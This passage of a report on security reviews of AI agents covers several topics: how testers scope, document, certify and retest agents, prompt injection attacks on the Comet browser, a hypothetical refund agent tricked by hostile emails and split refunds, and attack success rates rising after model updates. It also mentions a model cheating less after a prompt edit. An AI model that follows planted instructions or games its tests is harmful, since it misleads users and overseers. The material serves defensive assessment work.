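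Perplexity's head of security says in the post that the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". This is the client's own account and refers only to "these gaps", and the post doesn't describe any retest by the reviewers.

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that attackers could still use web pages to inject instructions into Comet. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. In October they published an attack that hid instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background. PPC Land reports that text recognition extracted the words from a screenshot and passed them to the model without separating them from the user's request.

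The Trail of Bits post doesn't mention screenshots. A reader can't tell whether the reviewers tested them and found no problems, ran out of time, or agreed to leave them out, or whether the feature even existed in April.

The same problem arises with a disputed claim about Comet's extensions. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, the security firm SquareX said it had found a hidden interface that could let an attacker run commands on a user's computer. Perplexity called the claim "entirely false" and said the interface required developer mode, the user's consent and a manual installation. SquareX replied that Perplexity had quietly updated Comet after its demonstration and that outside researchers had repeated the attack. The interface used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.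 The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents' features, lists MCP support for Comet. Trail of Bits' post doesn't mention MCP or extensions, so it can't help a reader decide who is right.

Trail of Bits' review of Comet was useful because it found serious weaknesses before the launch, when they were easiest to fix. But the fact that Comet had been reviewed was not evidence that it resisted prompt injection in general.

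### A fuller scope statement: ExpressAI

Cure53, a security firm in Berlin, wrote a much more detailed account of its review of ExpressAI, ExpressVPN's private AI assistant. ExpressAI can do less than Comet. The reviewed components include document processing and database queries that the model may write, but no browser or mailbox control. *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure 03.2026* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) divides the scope into five work packages, each with its own focus areas.

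| Item | Comet: public post | ExpressAI: full report |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | Not given | Named source archives, no release number |
| Model version and system prompt | Not given | Not in the scope statement |
| Main subject | The assistant's tools and the data paths between them | Encryption, access control, servers and cloud settings |
| Test environment | Not given | A named staging site and cloud region |
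| Methods | Threat model, then hand-made prompt injections | Attacks with access to source code and documentation |
| Effort | Not given | 22 days, shared among five senior testers |
| Dates | April 2025 | Two weeks in March 2026 |
| Exclusions | Not given | No separate list |
| Findings | Five exploits, described in outline | 19 numbered entries with severity and current status |

ExpressAI has the better scope record on nearly every item in the table, but a buyer worried about hostile instructions would learn more from the Comet post. Cure53's scope includes "injection and abuse vectors", but the injection tests it describes are conventional ones against databases and message queues. Neither the scope statement nor the account of methods mentions prompt injection. Readers can detect this omission because the scope record is precise, but they have to look for it.

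The ExpressAI report also shows why access to source code matters. The assistant processes conversations in an enclave, a protected part of a server that is supposed to shut out even the operator. Code in the user's browser was meant to check that the enclave was running the expected software. Heiderich and colleagues found that the code set the result to "true" without comparing anything. A tester without the code would probably have seen the check succeed and looked no further. ExpressVPN explained that the fault was left over from development. The software on a staging site can thus differ from the software customers use, and the difference may hide faults as well as add them.

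The number of findings is a bad way to compare products. Cure53 notes that two of its 19 ExpressAI entries are false positives, and a more thorough search of the same software might well have produced a longer list. WhatsApp's private AI processing, which can summarise users' messages, had two reviews in 2025. NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days on it, with three specialist teams. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 12 weeks of effort and 28 issues, eight of high severity. One of the eight was that outsiders could not rebuild the software image that runs on the servers, which made third-party review harder. If no one can rebuild the image, it is difficult to match a code version in a scope record to the running service.

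### Full reports and summary letters

Buyers often receive a letter of a page or two instead of the full report. HackerOne's *Pentest Deliverables* explains the difference for clients of its testing service. The report contains the findings, with their severity and retest status, and describes the scope, methods, tools and team. The "letter of attestation", which is not an attestation in the accounting sense, confirms the report's authenticity and scope. Clients typically use the letter to show others that they have had a test without revealing the weaknesses it found.

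Salesforce offers such a document for Agentforce, its platform for business agents. The *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2026), updated on 3 November, covers the tests performed and their scope but contains no details of findings, a limitation Salesforce states openly. It refers readers to the SOC 2 report for how the company handles vulnerabilities. A buyer can learn from that report that Salesforce has a process for dealing with findings and that an accountant examined it, but not what the testers found in Agentforce, or whether they found anything. Salesforce's *External Security Assessments* page lists similar summaries for Slack and other products.

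Assessment letters vary in how much they reveal about the work. Atlassian had the security company elttam test Rovo, its AI assistant, and published the resulting letter. Jones (2024), in *Letter of Assessment*, says that the test ran from 14 October to 21 November 2024 and that two consultants had access to code, internal documentation and engineers. That period has 29 working days, so the consultants could have spent up to 58 person-days on the test, but the letter doesn't give a figure. It also omits the version of Rovo tested, any exclusions from the test, and the findings.

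In the Rovo letter, Jones writes that the consultants gave priority to new features and to features that "had limited coverage in previous security tests". A reader of the earlier letters might not have guessed that coverage was limited. The consultants also attacked Rovo's prompt filters and models to try to make them break Atlassian's acceptable use policy or behave harmfully. They may have tested instructions that outsiders plant in a shared document, but Jones doesn't mention this, and a buyer shouldn't assume that "AI red teaming" always includes it.

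An assessment letter can describe the review's scope more exactly without helping attackers. Tesserent's *Bamboo Data Center Letter of Assessment* (2025), which covers a conventional Atlassian product, states that one consultant spent 20 days assessing version 11.0.0 in April and May 2025. The developer of an AI agent could also give the model version and list what the review excluded, with little risk.

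Developers have good reasons to withhold the full report. Atlassian's *Our Approach to External Security Testing* says the company does so because it gives testers so much internal information. Outsiders may therefore be able to read least about the reviews with the most access, which are likely to be the most informative. As a compromise, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a standard public summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions. Salesforce's summary covers only the scope. Serious buyers can also ask to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, or at least ask how many high-severity findings remain open.

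### Which statements the refund report supports

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) lists what someone must specify before people can check a claim about an agent: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for deciding. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

In Zhao's example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. One email sent without a valid approval contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the records captured every external email in the period and that each one had an approval. Zhao designed the method for checking logs, but it also works for the refund review, where the evidence is the report and its scope record.

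| Statement about the refund agent | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Outside specialists reviewed release 2.3 in June 2026" | Supported | The report gives the version and dates |
| "They found five weaknesses in it" | Supported | F-1 to F-5 |
| "In their tests, a customer account could not raise the $100 limit" | Supported | They tried this and recorded the attempts |
| "The agent ignores instructions planted in emails" | Contradicted | F-1 |
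| "No order gets more than $100 back without approval" | Contradicted | F-2 |
| "Release 2.3 has no other weaknesses" | Undecidable | 20 person-days can't cover every possible attack |
| "Images attached to emails can't mislead the agent" | Undecidable | In scope, but not tested |
| "The payment provider would block an excessive refund" | Undecidable | An assumption about an excluded component |
| "The calendar tool is safe" | Undecidable | Out of scope |
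| "The agent we sell today is secure" | Undecidable | It names no version and doesn't define "secure" |

"Certified" is missing from the table because the review could not lead to a certificate.

#### No findings, not tested and out of scope

"No findings" means that the reviewers tested something and recorded no weakness, as with the attempts to raise the refund limit. A buyer should ask how hard they tried. "Not tested" means that something was in scope but the reviewers didn't get to it, as with the attached images, and a buyer should ask when it will be tested. "Out of scope" means that the two sides agreed not to test something, as with the payment provider. The provider may have had its own review, which the buyer can ask for.

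A part of the software with no findings may have had very little testing. In Cure53's ExpressAI report, Heiderich and colleagues write that, despite "strenuous efforts", they found no directly exploitable flaws of a common type in the web pages. By contrast, the Privacy Guides Community's *Forward Email's security audit by Cure53 is live!* (2026) quotes Cure53 as saying that the email service's mail stack and internal services "received only cursory attention" compared with other parts. A summary that gave only the number of findings for each part would not show this difference in effort.

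Short summaries often don't distinguish components that were tested without findings from components that were never tested. The refund agent's seller could truthfully write that "independent experts examined the agent and reported no problems with the payment provider or calendar", even though the experts tested neither. A table with a green tick for each component without findings would mislead readers in the same way.

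Published accounts can make a review sound like a pass even when no one is lying. CyberInsider reported in a headline that WhatsApp's AI system "passes security audit", with "asterisks", though NCC Group's review had no pass mark. According to TechNadu's *ExpressVPN Puts Its Privacy Tools to the Test*, ExpressVPN describes its reviews as part of a "verified privacy stack" of several products, while its head of security sees audits as a continuing process rather than a one-time certification. The latter description is more accurate, though longer and harder to remember.

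### Narrow scopes

The usual argument for a narrow scope is that testers can examine each part in more depth. The 22 days spent on ExpressAI averaged 4.4 days for each of the five work packages. A sixth package on prompt injection would have cut that to 3.7 days unless ExpressVPN paid for more time. Atlassian also prefers focused tests for major new features. Its testers may, for example, start by assuming that an attacker already controls one part of the system and see how far they can get. This saves the days they might otherwise spend breaking in, and it can let them answer a question that they might never reach in a general test.

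Cost also limits the scope of a review, especially for small developers. Atlassian estimates that most marketplace apps need two to five days of testing at $1,000 a day. The testers know something about how the app works but don't see its code. At the same daily rate, the refund agent's review would cost $20,000 and NCC Group's work on WhatsApp $115,000, and specialists who read code probably charge more. If buyers insisted on a complete review of every agent, many small sellers would presumably buy a broad but shallow one, or none.

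Trail of Bits' review of the Comet browser concentrated on one serious outcome, the theft of a user's emails, and found five ways to cause it. The narrow scope seems to have served Perplexity well. The danger came from how little outsiders knew about the review's limits, since anyone who took it as general approval of the browser would have been wrong within months.

A narrow scope is therefore a reasonable choice if the seller publishes its limits and someone else covers the important parts it leaves out. It is harder to defend when it excludes part of a likely attack. The refund review leaves out the calendar tool, which brings in text written by outsiders, and the payment provider, through which the money leaves. An attacker could put hostile instructions in a meeting invitation and get the agent to issue a refund, and the reviewers would have tested neither the start nor the end of that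 attack. Spending a few extra days testing the whole attack, with the provider's own test system in place of the stand-in, would probably help a buyer more than spending them looking for a sixth weakness in the harness. Without that testing, the company might fix F-1 by filtering incoming email and still be open to an attack through the invitation. A buyer's only warning would be the line in the scope record that excludes the calendar tool.

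## How long does a result hold when the agent changes?

The scope record for the refund agent ties the review's results to release 2.3, one fixed model version and the first half of June 2026. Suppose the company obtains a twelve-month certificate for that release on 1 July, then moves to a newer model in September. A buyer who checks in December finds a valid certificate, but the tests it is based on are six months old and nobody ran them on the model customers now use.

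Three facts about a result are easy to confuse. The date of the evidence is when someone last examined the software, and it limits which attacks the testers could have known about. The validity period is how long the scheme lets the holder show the certificate. The versions covered are the ones the result applies to, and a single update can move every customer to a version that isn't covered overnight.

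Common Criteria clearly separates a certificate's technical validity from its administrative validity. *Certificate validity* (2021), a short rule from the scheme's development board (CCDB), treats a certificate as technically valid only at the time of issue, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. Administrative validity, five years by default, is how long the certificate stays on the public list before it moves to an archive. The board chose five years to balance the needs of certification bodies and businesses, not as an estimate of how long a product will resist attack.

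### Common Criteria after a change

A developer who wants to keep a certificate for a changed product writes an impact analysis report, which lists each change and its effect on the evidence. The certification body then decides whether the changes are minor or major. Under CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), minor changes lead to "maintenance", in which the body adds the new version to the certificate's listing. It usually bases this on the developer's own analysis and regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has broken. Major changes lead to "re-evaluation", in which a laboratory examines the product again, reusing earlier results that still apply, before the body issues a new certificate. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) shows that Sweden's certification body now uses a 2024 edition of these rules and still offers both routes.

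The amount of changed code is a poor guide to whether a result still holds, since a tiny edit can undermine a lot of evidence. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. IPA, which runs Japan's certification scheme, therefore asks developers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the one first certified. This check would be especially important for a company that edits its agent's prompt every week.

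Even so, replacing an agent's model, the most important change to it, could count as minor. According to CCDB, a change to software outside the target of evaluation is likely to be minor if the interface stays the same. A developer who put the model in the "operational environment" might therefore switch models and keep the certificate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) gives a certification body firmer grounds to object, because it defines a major change as any change to the product or its environment that may reduce the assurance in the certificate.

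Maintenance doesn't include a check against new attacks, but the developer can ask for a "re-assessment", in which the laboratory searches the unchanged product for weaknesses again. Under the 2021 rules, a good result extends the certificate if the developer publishes the report. After a bad result, the certificate keeps its original end date if the public can see the lower level that the product reached, but it is archived if the developer keeps the report private. Under EUCC, the certification body should withdraw the certificate after a failed re-assessment, though it may issue a new one with a different scope.

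### Surveillance audits and bridge letters

Certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 normally last three years. Between full audits, the certifier does a smaller "surveillance audit" at least once a year, the first within twelve months of the decision to certify. The company must also tell the certifier about significant changes, such as a new owner or a wider scope. A new model in one product rarely counts as a significant change, because the certificate covers how the company manages security. An auditor would more likely ask whether staff followed the company's procedure for changing models.

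A SOC 2 Type II report has no expiry date, but it covers a period that has already ended. For example, someone who read Fragment's report in December 2025 would have had no evidence from the accountant about the previous seven months.

Companies often fill such gaps with a "bridge letter", which Foster-Key and Behl's *How bridge letters help mind the gap between audit periods* describes as a brief letter that management signs. The accountant has no part in it, and Sensiba's *Understanding Bridge Letters for SOC 2* calls the result "interim (and unverified) assurance". According to Linford & Co's *What Are Bridge (aka Gap) Letters*, most cover no more than three months, and AICPA's guidance sets no requirements for them. Linford & Co suggests including a disclaimer that the letter doesn't replace the report.

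A bridge letter for an agent can be accurate but misleading. If the company's control is "we test every new model before release", management can truthfully write that its controls have not changed, even if it has replaced the model twice. Buyers should ask for a letter that lists changes to models, tools and permissions since the audit period ended.

### FedRAMP's rules on significant change

FedRAMP's consolidated rules, published in June 2026, replace the term "authorisation" with "certification", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains, and require providers to report quarterly. Providers now give notice of changes instead of submitting requests. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes into four types.

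| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal patches and code improvements | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, within 5 after finishing and within 5 after verification |
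| Class change | Moving to another certification class | Get a new assessment |

An agency could therefore learn about a new model two weeks after its staff started using it. The provider should verify the service after such a change, but the rules don't specify an attack test. A provider could plausibly treat an edited system prompt as a normal improvement and tell nobody. The rules categorize changes by their effect on the service and its data. That is reasonable for cloud software in general, but a prompt edit can make an agent easier to fool without changing the data flows.

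The rules have applied to new certifications under FedRAMP 20x, the programme's newer route, since 4 July 2026. They become compulsory for existing 20x certifications and for the traditional route on 1 January 2027. The traditional route has a grace period until 1 June. In February, FedRAMP said it wanted most providers on the traditional route to adopt the new process by the end of 2026. The rules list classes B to D, but not the Class A tier for companies that already have a SOC 2 report.

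### What updates have done to security

A newer model can be easier to attack than the one it replaces. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it reported that the new model was "somewhat less robust" in several agent settings, including against prompt injection, but that safeguards closed the gap in practice. According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment without safeguards, a higher rate than for Opus 4.7. In browser tests across 129 environments, with ten attempts in each, the success rate without safeguards had fallen with each model generation, to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The same update could therefore have made a company's coding agent easier to attack and its browser agent harder to attack.

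OpenAI's published figures also got worse after an update. Its robustness score against attacks it already knew, delivered through connectors to outside services, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the success rate rose roughly eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI gave only the score, so outsiders can't tell which attacks caused the fall.

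Chat models show similar reversals, though these are weaker evidence about agents. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared Anthropic's releases using the same 7,826 harmful requests and the same five judge models. Two kinds of attack succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5 and 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise. Anthropic's own safety tests of the closely related Mythos 5.1 gave mixed results compared with Mythos 5.

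*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports attack success rates of 19.0% for Google's Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Three runs per model were too few to establish statistical significance, but Gemma 3 did worst in every run. Attacks found on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, so a new model that passes a retest with the old attacks may still be vulnerable to different ones.

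Switching to another company's model can matter even more. In a public competition, 464 people made more than 271,000 prompt injection attempts against agents running on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. These rates varied more with the model's family and training than with its general ability. Attacks that beat the most robust models also succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts against other models, but attacks that beat less robust models rarely worked on the more robust ones. Attacks that have beaten the most robust models are therefore a good starting point for testing a replacement model.

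Prompt edits can also have large effects. In peralice's test, an extra line in the prompt made Fable 5.2 cheat much less often. Anthropic largely dealt with some user safety problems in Fable 5 by editing the system prompt of its own chat service. A company that runs the model with a different prompt presumably doesn't get that fix.

An agent may also change without a new version number. In a small manual test for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next, under the same model name. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed its systems. Randomness in the model's output could also explain a single failure, so the result doesn't prove there was a hidden update, but it is a reason to keep monitoring.

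### Which evidence survives a change

Evidence survives if the change leaves alone everything the result depended on. The table applies this to the refund agent.

| Change | Earlier evidence that still holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Code review of the harness; tests of limits that ordinary code enforces | All prompt injection tests, with old and new attacks, on every model that may answer |
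| Edited system prompt | The same harness evidence; earlier attack results only as a rough guide | The full regression set, attacks aimed at the edited passage, and ordinary requests |
| New tool or connector | Tests of the old tools' own code | The new tool, any text it brings in, and its combinations with the old tools |
| Wider permissions | Tests of unaffected tools; the rate at which emails fool the model, if its prompt and tool descriptions stay the same | The permission check at its new limit, and the severity of every open finding |
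| Longer memory | Tests that start with empty memory and last one session | Planted text that resurfaces later, separation between customers, and deletion |

A proof about the permission check also holds when the model is replaced, provided that the code is unchanged and the proof assumes nothing about the model. A fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further on a company's own examples, should count as a new version. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that an update for one narrow task may change what a model refuses in other tasks, and that combining several trained add-ons may invalidate the assumptions under which each passed its tests.

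A new tool affects more than its own part of the software. The refund agent has five tools, which allow 60 sequences of three different tools. A sixth tool doubles that to 120 sequences, so the June review can't have covered more than half of them.

With wider permissions, an attack may succeed just as often but do more damage. If the company raises the refund limit from $100 to $500, a hostile email that obtains one unjustified refund can cost five times as much. Longer memory gives an attack more time to take effect. The reviewers found that text from one customer's email could enter the agent's notes. If the company keeps those notes for a year instead of a week, an instruction planted in them could affect another customer's request months later.

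*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, has a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's decisions:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)].

Here x is a request, and g_old and g_new are the kinds of outcome the old and new versions produce for it, such as "answer", "refuse" or "pass to a person". If the refund agent's company replays 1,000 stored requests and 20 of them get a different kind of outcome, D is 2%, and an engineer can read those 20 cases, some of which may be improvements. But D can be zero even if the agent starts including another customer's address in its answers, because the outcome is still "answer", so testers need to score the content as well. *RADE* recommends running each update on fresh cases in addition to the stored ones.

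*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families and found that average accuracy could rise while the new model got worse on particular cases. The average score alone is therefore not enough to show that an earlier result still holds. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which cases would get worse, so a company that wants to save money by retesting only the cases at risk has no dependable way to choose them.

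### Frequent retesting

Much of this work is easy to repeat. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a fixed set of important cases whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or the main document collection changes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) would add every new failure to the set and release updates to a small share of traffic first. Testers can also hide some tests from whoever edits the prompt. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), an automated tool revises the prompt for new rules without seeing the old tests, and the regression score is the share of old tests that still pass. If the tool could see those tests, it might fit the prompt to them.

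Frequent tests can also catch a bad version that an annual test would miss. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) studied the gap between the functionality and security of AI-written code. With 50 attempts per task, the gap widened for the middle versions of three developers' models, but comparing only the first and newest versions would show it narrowing.

Having skilled people devise new attacks costs much more. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. If the refund company bought a $20,000 review for each new model at that pace, it would spend about $100,000 a year, not counting reviews prompted by changes to its tools. AIUC-1's three-monthly tests would also miss some versions or reach them late. Small regressions are hard to detect. By the usual statistical conventions, a tester needs about 4,700 independent attempts on each version for an 80% chance of noticing that an attack success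 rate has doubled from 0.5% to 1%. A change as large as the one in OpenAI's score would show up within a few hundred attempts.

The grader can change as well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates to models that mark essays and found that all five changed how severely the models marked. Security tests often use language models to judge whether an attack succeeded, so a new judge could show a false regression or hide a real one. Testers can avoid this by having the new judge score the old answers too.

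The strictest proposal, in *Recursive Governance* (2026), would suspend an agent when the provider releases a new version of its model, until the agent passes a new validation. Agents in the two highest risk tiers could not get a waiver. If a company used an agent for support, its staff would have to answer the mail themselves several times a year. Suspension makes sense when the provider switches the model automatically, but seems excessive if the company can stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

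### Pinning the assessed version

Staying on a fixed version is called pinning. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends it where providers allow it, because the company then decides when to update. Pinning also keeps the software close to what the reviewers examined, and it has almost no drawbacks at first.

A company can pin its own code, prompts and tools, but a model on someone else's servers is harder to keep unchanged. The provider may change its filters or the software that runs the model, and will eventually retire the version. Companies that run a downloadable model themselves have more control. Pinning also doesn't stop attackers from improving, as Gray Swan's did against Opus 4.8.

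Freezing an agent's whole configuration, including its safeguards, also means going without security improvements. On Gray Swan's benchmark as it stood when Opus 5 came out, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Better safeguards can help as much as a better model. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment against Opus 4.5, and the success rate was 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

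Government rules sometimes impose this delay on purpose. New Zealand's security manual forbids agencies to patch high-assurance products until GCSB, the intelligence agency responsible for the manual, has assessed the patch and specifically directed them to apply it. This caution is understandable for equipment that protects classified information, where a bad patch could do great harm, but it leaves the known weakness open in the meantime. EUCC's rules can create a similar tension because they list fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change.

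EUCC lets developers release patches for confirmed vulnerabilities with critical effects before re-evaluation, if a laboratory assessed their patching process during the original certification. They must then send the patch to the laboratory for re-evaluation within five working days, according to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex. ISO/IEC has drafted a similar patch management extension to Common Criteria, which covers the initial product and the patching process but not the patched product. FedRAMP lets providers make even transformative changes during an emergency and complete the notices and assessment afterwards.

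The refund company could write the same exception into its own rules. It would pin the model and the prompt, and test each new version before switching. If the harness had a serious weakness, the company would release a fix the same day, after a quick run of the regression set, and get an outside check within the week. Until then it would be running code that no outsider had examined, but that is usually better than leaving in place a weakness an attacker already knows how to exploit.

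## How are findings recorded, retested and closed?

After a company ships a fix, someone has to test whether it works. The refund agent's reviewers reported five findings in release 2.3. By mid-July the company has shipped release 2.4, and its developers have marked all five tickets "resolved". The reviewers return on 20 July to check. How much a buyer can later learn about those weaknesses depends on what the company and the reviewers recorded.

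### The record of one finding

Finding F-2 describes a flaw that lets a customer get around the $100 limit by requesting several small refunds. In June the reviewers wrote an email in which a dishonest customer asks for $240 back in three payments of $80. They sent it 40 times, each time with a fresh copy of the order. The agent paid out more than $100 without asking anyone in 12 of the tries, and refused or passed the request to a person in the other 28.

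The reviewers fill in the first four entries of the record in June, and the rest are added as the work goes on. After the retest, the record looks like this.

| Field | Entry for F-2 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | F-2 |
| Severity | High |
| Affected version | Release 2.3, with its build number, model version and system prompt |
| Evidence | The email, the logs of all 40 tries and the count of successes (12) |
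| Owner | The engineer responsible for payments, by name |
| Fix version | Release 2.4, same model; the harness now adds up all refunds on an order |
| Retest date | 20 July 2026 |
| Tester | One of the two June reviewers, by name |
| Method | Read the changed code, called the refund tool directly, sent the June email 59 times, then tried variants |
| Result | Fixed; no try got more than $100 back without approval |

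Both version entries need to include the model and the prompt, because a new model could stop the attack even if the harness is unchanged. The evidence should include failed attempts, so that the retest can be compared with a success rate, such as 12 of 40, rather than with a screenshot of one successful attack.

Trail of Bits adds some fields that suit agents well. In its sample report, each finding has a severity for how bad the outcome could be and a separate "difficulty" for how hard the weakness is to reach. F-2 would get a low difficulty because anyone who can write an email can try it. Each finding also has a step-by-step exploit scenario, so a later tester doesn't have to guess what the first one did, and both a short-term and a long-term recommendation. For F-2, the short-term recommendation might be to add up the refunds on each order, and the long-term one to move every spending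 rule out of the model's instructions and into the harness.

Nobody should overwrite an earlier entry in a finding's record. If a finding fails its first retest and passes the second, the record should include both results and their dates, so readers can see that the weakness was hard to remove. Trail of Bits appends retest results to the original report, which keeps the history in one document. HackerOne lets a client request a final report that marks the findings "Fixed" once the tester has retested all of them and agrees. A buyer who sees only the final report may never learn about any failed fixes.

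### Resolved, verified and accepted

A record needs a small set of statuses that everyone uses in the same way.

| Status | Meaning | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The tester checked a named version and could no longer exploit the weakness, in its original form or in variants | The tester |
| Partly fixed | The change stops some ways of exploiting the weakness, but at least one still works | The tester |
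| Not fixed | The attack still works, or nobody changed anything relevant | The tester |
| Not verified | Nobody has checked yet, or the check was inconclusive | The tester, or nobody yet |
| Risk accepted | The company has decided to leave the weakness in place for now | A named person at the company |

Unlike the other statuses, the last one records a decision about the software rather than how it behaves. A weakness is just as easy to exploit after the company accepts its risk. The sample report from Trail of Bits therefore marks one such finding "Open · risk accepted", since a hurried reader could take "accepted" alone to mean that the weakness had been fixed.

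The table deliberately omits "resolved". Developers typically set that status when they merge a change, to show that they believe the work is done. This is useful to record, but in its own field. The tester's "verified" goes in another field, which only someone who didn't write the fix should be able to set. After the developer marks the finding resolved and until the tester verifies the fix, the finding's status is "not verified".

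Patch the Planet, a joint programme of Trail of Bits and OpenAI to find and repair weaknesses in open-source software, shows how much the totals at these stages can differ. In early November 2026, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* listed 2,055 issues reported, 679 patches written and 472 patches accepted by the projects' maintainers. Any of these totals could be described as "issues addressed". Trail of Bits also points out that a maintainer's acceptance doesn't prove that a patch is correct.

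#### Records that programs can read

NIST publishes a common format for such records, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which supports XML, JSON and YAML. Its format for assessment results splits what the refund agent's reviewers call a finding into several linked entries. An "observation" contains what a tester saw, the method, the collection date, the evidence and, optionally, an expiry date. A "risk" describes the weakness, with a status such as "open", "remediating" or "closed" and a dated log of changes. OSCAL reserves the word "finding" for the assessor's conclusion about whether a control meets its objective, so an OSCAL finding can be positive.

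For F-2, the 40 emails in June and the retest in July would be two observations linked to one risk, and the second would not replace the first. A buyer with many suppliers could then use a program to list every risk closed without a later test. However, OSCAL's standard statuses for a risk don't include "partly fixed", and the format doesn't stop a supplier from marking a risk "closed" just because a developer said it was fixed.

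### What a retest covers

Agentpedia's *fix-review* (2026) reproduces a retest procedure that Trail of Bits wrote for AI coding agents, though a person could follow it just as well. The reviewer lists every change between two exact versions of the code, one from before the fixes and one from after. For each finding, the reviewer identifies the relevant changes and checks whether they remove the root cause or only a symptom. The reviewer then assigns one of four statuses, which correspond to the first four in the table above. To mark a finding as fixed, the reviewer must give the identifier of the code change and the lines involved, and explain how they remove the cause.

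The procedure also lists excuses that a reviewer must not accept. A developer's note that a change fixes a finding is not proof, because the note may be wrong. Passing tests are also weak evidence, because they may not cover the fix. The reviewer must check every finding, including the minor ones, and look for new bugs even in a small change.

Comparing code in this way works well for F-3, where the order lookup accepted any order number, because the tester can see whether the new code checks that the order belongs to the customer. It works badly for F-1, the hostile email that obtains an undeserved refund, because no line of code determines how the model will respond to an email. The model and the prompt may not be in the code repository either. For an agent, the tester therefore has to both read the changes and repeat the attacks.

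In *Your AI agent fixed the bug, but what else did it change?* (2026), Trail of Bits describes a stricter way to repeat an attack, the "three-arm proof". The tester runs the same attack on the old code, where it must succeed, and on the patched code, where it must fail. The tester then removes the patch and repeats the attack, which must succeed again. This rules out other reasons for the attack's failure on the patched code, such as a change in the test environment.

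The third run, on the old release, matters more for an agent than for most software. Suppose the model's provider had improved its own filters in early July without announcing it. The reviewers' email would fail on both release 2.3 and release 2.4, and the company's fix might have done nothing. If the old attack no longer works on the old release, the fix should be marked "not verified". The F-2 email worked in only 12 of 40 tries, so one try on the old release isn't enough. Twenty tries would almost certainly include a success if the old rate still held.

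#### Why a retest is not a new review

A retest checks whether named findings have been fixed in a named version. Under the Trail of Bits procedure, the reviewer also looks through the changes for new bugs, but doesn't assess what an attacker could do with release 2.4 as a whole. If that release also let the agent read attached PDF files, the reviewers could correctly close F-2 without testing one. The images they ran out of time for in June remain untested, and the calendar tool is still out of scope. The June review took 20 person-days, while a retest of five findings might take two or three.

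The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, applies to organisations that handle card data. Under requirement 11.4.4 of version 4.0.1, published in 2024, they must correct exploitable weaknesses found in a penetration test, prioritised by risk, and repeat the penetration testing to verify the corrections. Separate requirements call for a full test at least once a year and after any significant change, so a company that has passed its retest may still need a new test if its system has changed significantly.

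The rule gives buyers something firm to rely on, since a developer's statement that a hole is closed doesn't satisfy it. But the standard lets a company's own staff do the testing if they are qualified and independent of the people who run the system. It also sets no number of times a test must be repeated. That makes little difference for a password check, which either works or doesn't, but how many repetitions are enough is the hardest question in retesting an agent, and the standard leaves it open.

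### How often a first fix falls short

Retests matter because developers' first fixes do not always work. In September 2026, Trail of Bits published figures from its records of 236 security assessments from 2024 to 2026. Developers had submitted first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities, and 283 of those fixes (12.5%) did not fully resolve the problem, even though the developers maintained the software themselves, had detailed reports and knew that the reviewers would check their work. The true rate may well be higher, because clients sometimes corrected a mistake after an informal chat, and those failed attempts were not recorded.

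At that rate, if each fix succeeds or fails independently, a company with five findings has a 51% chance of fixing all five correctly at the first attempt. A company that reports doing so could be telling the truth, but a buyer has good reason to ask who checked the fixes.

#### Patches written by AI

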